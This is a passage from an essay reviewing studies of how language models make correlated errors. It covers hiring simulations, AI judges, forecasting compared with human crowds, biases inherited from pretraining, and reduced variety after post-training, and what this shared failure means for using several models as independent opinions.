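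Even strangers who err on a question will choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If 75% of the people who err choose one wrong answer, 15% choose another and 10% choose a third, two strangers who both err will match about 60% of the time. This is why Jo and colleagues found much less excess agreement in data from the same two tests once they allowed for the difficulty of each answer option.

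The models' agreement affects anyone they evaluate, whatever its cause. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants for a job. If every employer ranked applicants at random, only about one applicant in 300 would get no interview (0.75²⁰). When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about one in five got none. Some of those applicants were presumably unsuitable, but anyone the models wrongly ranked low had little chance of an interview elsewhere.

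Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. If the same is true of people, copying only the best in each field would leave less variety than one would expect from the number of people copied.

Mistakes in the tests could explain part of this pattern. Suppose the official answers are wrong on 2% of the questions. If a good model is marked wrong on 5% of the questions, two fifths of its apparent errors may come from the faulty answers, and every other good model will make the same "errors". The faulty answers would account for at most 4% of the apparent errors of a poor model that is marked wrong on half of the questions.

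Newer models show a similar pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested models that judged which of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between models in Google's Gemini family. At a correlation of 0.42, no number of judges would be worth more than 2.4 independent ones. The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. A weaker model may offer a more independent second opinion than another leading model, but it is wrong more often.

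Groups of models have holdouts too, but they are hard to identify, and a correct minority helps only if the others can recognize it. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of 15 models. A majority vote got only 84.3% right, worse than the best single model (90.5%). The models that erred chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, so the mistaken majority looked convincing.

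### Forecasts by models and people

Spiro compared models directly with a human crowd. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimated the probability of a "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77. Spiro gives a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, which may be too low. By the formula for the effective number of minds, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent models. Spiro gives a figure of 1.3, which the formula would give only for an unlimited number of equally similar models.

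Some of that correlation is bad luck, since even perfect forecasters are wrong together when something unlikely happens. But luck probably doesn't explain all of it, because the crowd's mean squared error was 0.084, about half of the models' 0.161 to 0.183. By Spiro's figures, averaging the three models would have reduced their error only to about 0.15.

The comparison was slightly uneven. The crowd's forecast combined predictions from at least 20 people per question, who could follow the news, whereas the models had only the question and some background. But the models may have learnt some of the outcomes in training. Spiro identified 27% of the questions as likely cases of this, and leaving them out barely changed the correlation.

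The models in Spiro's paper were already old when it appeared. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a model they had trained to forecast. On 113 questions, Gemini, GPT-5 and Kimi made similar forecasts, while Grok and their own model differed more. The best combination of five forecasts used two from their own model and one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok. Leaving out Grok worsened the combined forecast the most, although Grok was the third most accurate model by itself.

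All five models received the same background research, so their differences did not come from different evidence. The specially trained model was a version of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Extra training may therefore make copies useful to each other, but the researchers did not test the untrained version for comparison.

### What the models' agreement reveals about people

If models from separate companies make the same errors because they learnt them from human writing, their agreement is partly evidence that people are alike.

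Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, investigated where models' biases come from. They swapped the sets of examples used to teach two small models, OLMo and T5, to follow instructions, then measured 32 cognitive biases. A model's pattern of biases depended more on pretraining, when it first learns from a huge amount of text, than on the examples it saw afterwards.

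That fits the idea that models inherit biases from human writing, but learning from human text evidently doesn't guarantee a human bias. In their released versions, T5 favored certainty, as most people did in Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 experiment, whereas OLMo leaned slightly the other way.

Other evidence for inheritance is mixed. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that changing a single word in an everyday reasoning problem could make both people and models more or less accurate. Spiro's comparison of human and model biases across five topics found a correlation of 0.87, but it falls to about 0.55 without the technology questions. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), some researchers have found weaker anchoring in larger models and in models that reason before answering, while others have found that anchoring persists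 in stronger GPT models.

Models also share errors that people do not make, and these errors can't be evidence that people are alike. In one experiment that Wu and colleagues used, participants saw an object under a cloth and had to say which of two uncovered objects it was. Of 29 people, 97% correctly chose a bicycle. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 chose a table in all ten runs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in nine of ten. Wu and colleagues picked this example because it was extreme, but *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) found a similar pattern. When eight models judged whether arguments would change their minds, they agreed with each other considerably more than with people.

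Even when models do inherit an error, individual people may still vary widely. A model learns from so many authors that their personal biases may largely cancel, as they do in a crowd's average. In the example of the bull, two people's errors had a correlation of 0.31 across many questions. The average errors of two enormous crowds from the same population would have a correlation of nearly 1, because only the shared bias would remain. Two models could agree for the same reason. Their agreement would then be evidence that humanity has a shared bias, but not that nearly everyone has it.

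Runs of one model may be so alike partly because of the later stages of training, when companies teach models to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes how models' answers become more uniform in these stages. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that larger models were no less varied than smaller ones before this training but were less varied after it. In survey experiments described in *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026), models with such training varied less than people, while models without it gave unstable and often unusable answers. Some of the sameness therefore comes from this training rather than from how people think.

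Models could also fail together because the same things are missing from their training data. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, prove that retraining on the same data does not solve a problem that lies in the data. Suppose a bank trains a lending program on 1,000 past customers, and one person in 1,000 belongs to an unusual group of reliable borrowers. The data has a 37% chance of containing nobody from that group, in which case every program trained on it may turn them down. If three banks each collected their own data, the chance of all three missing the group would be only about 5%. Copies of people with very different brains could have the same problem if those people had all learnt from the same textbooks.
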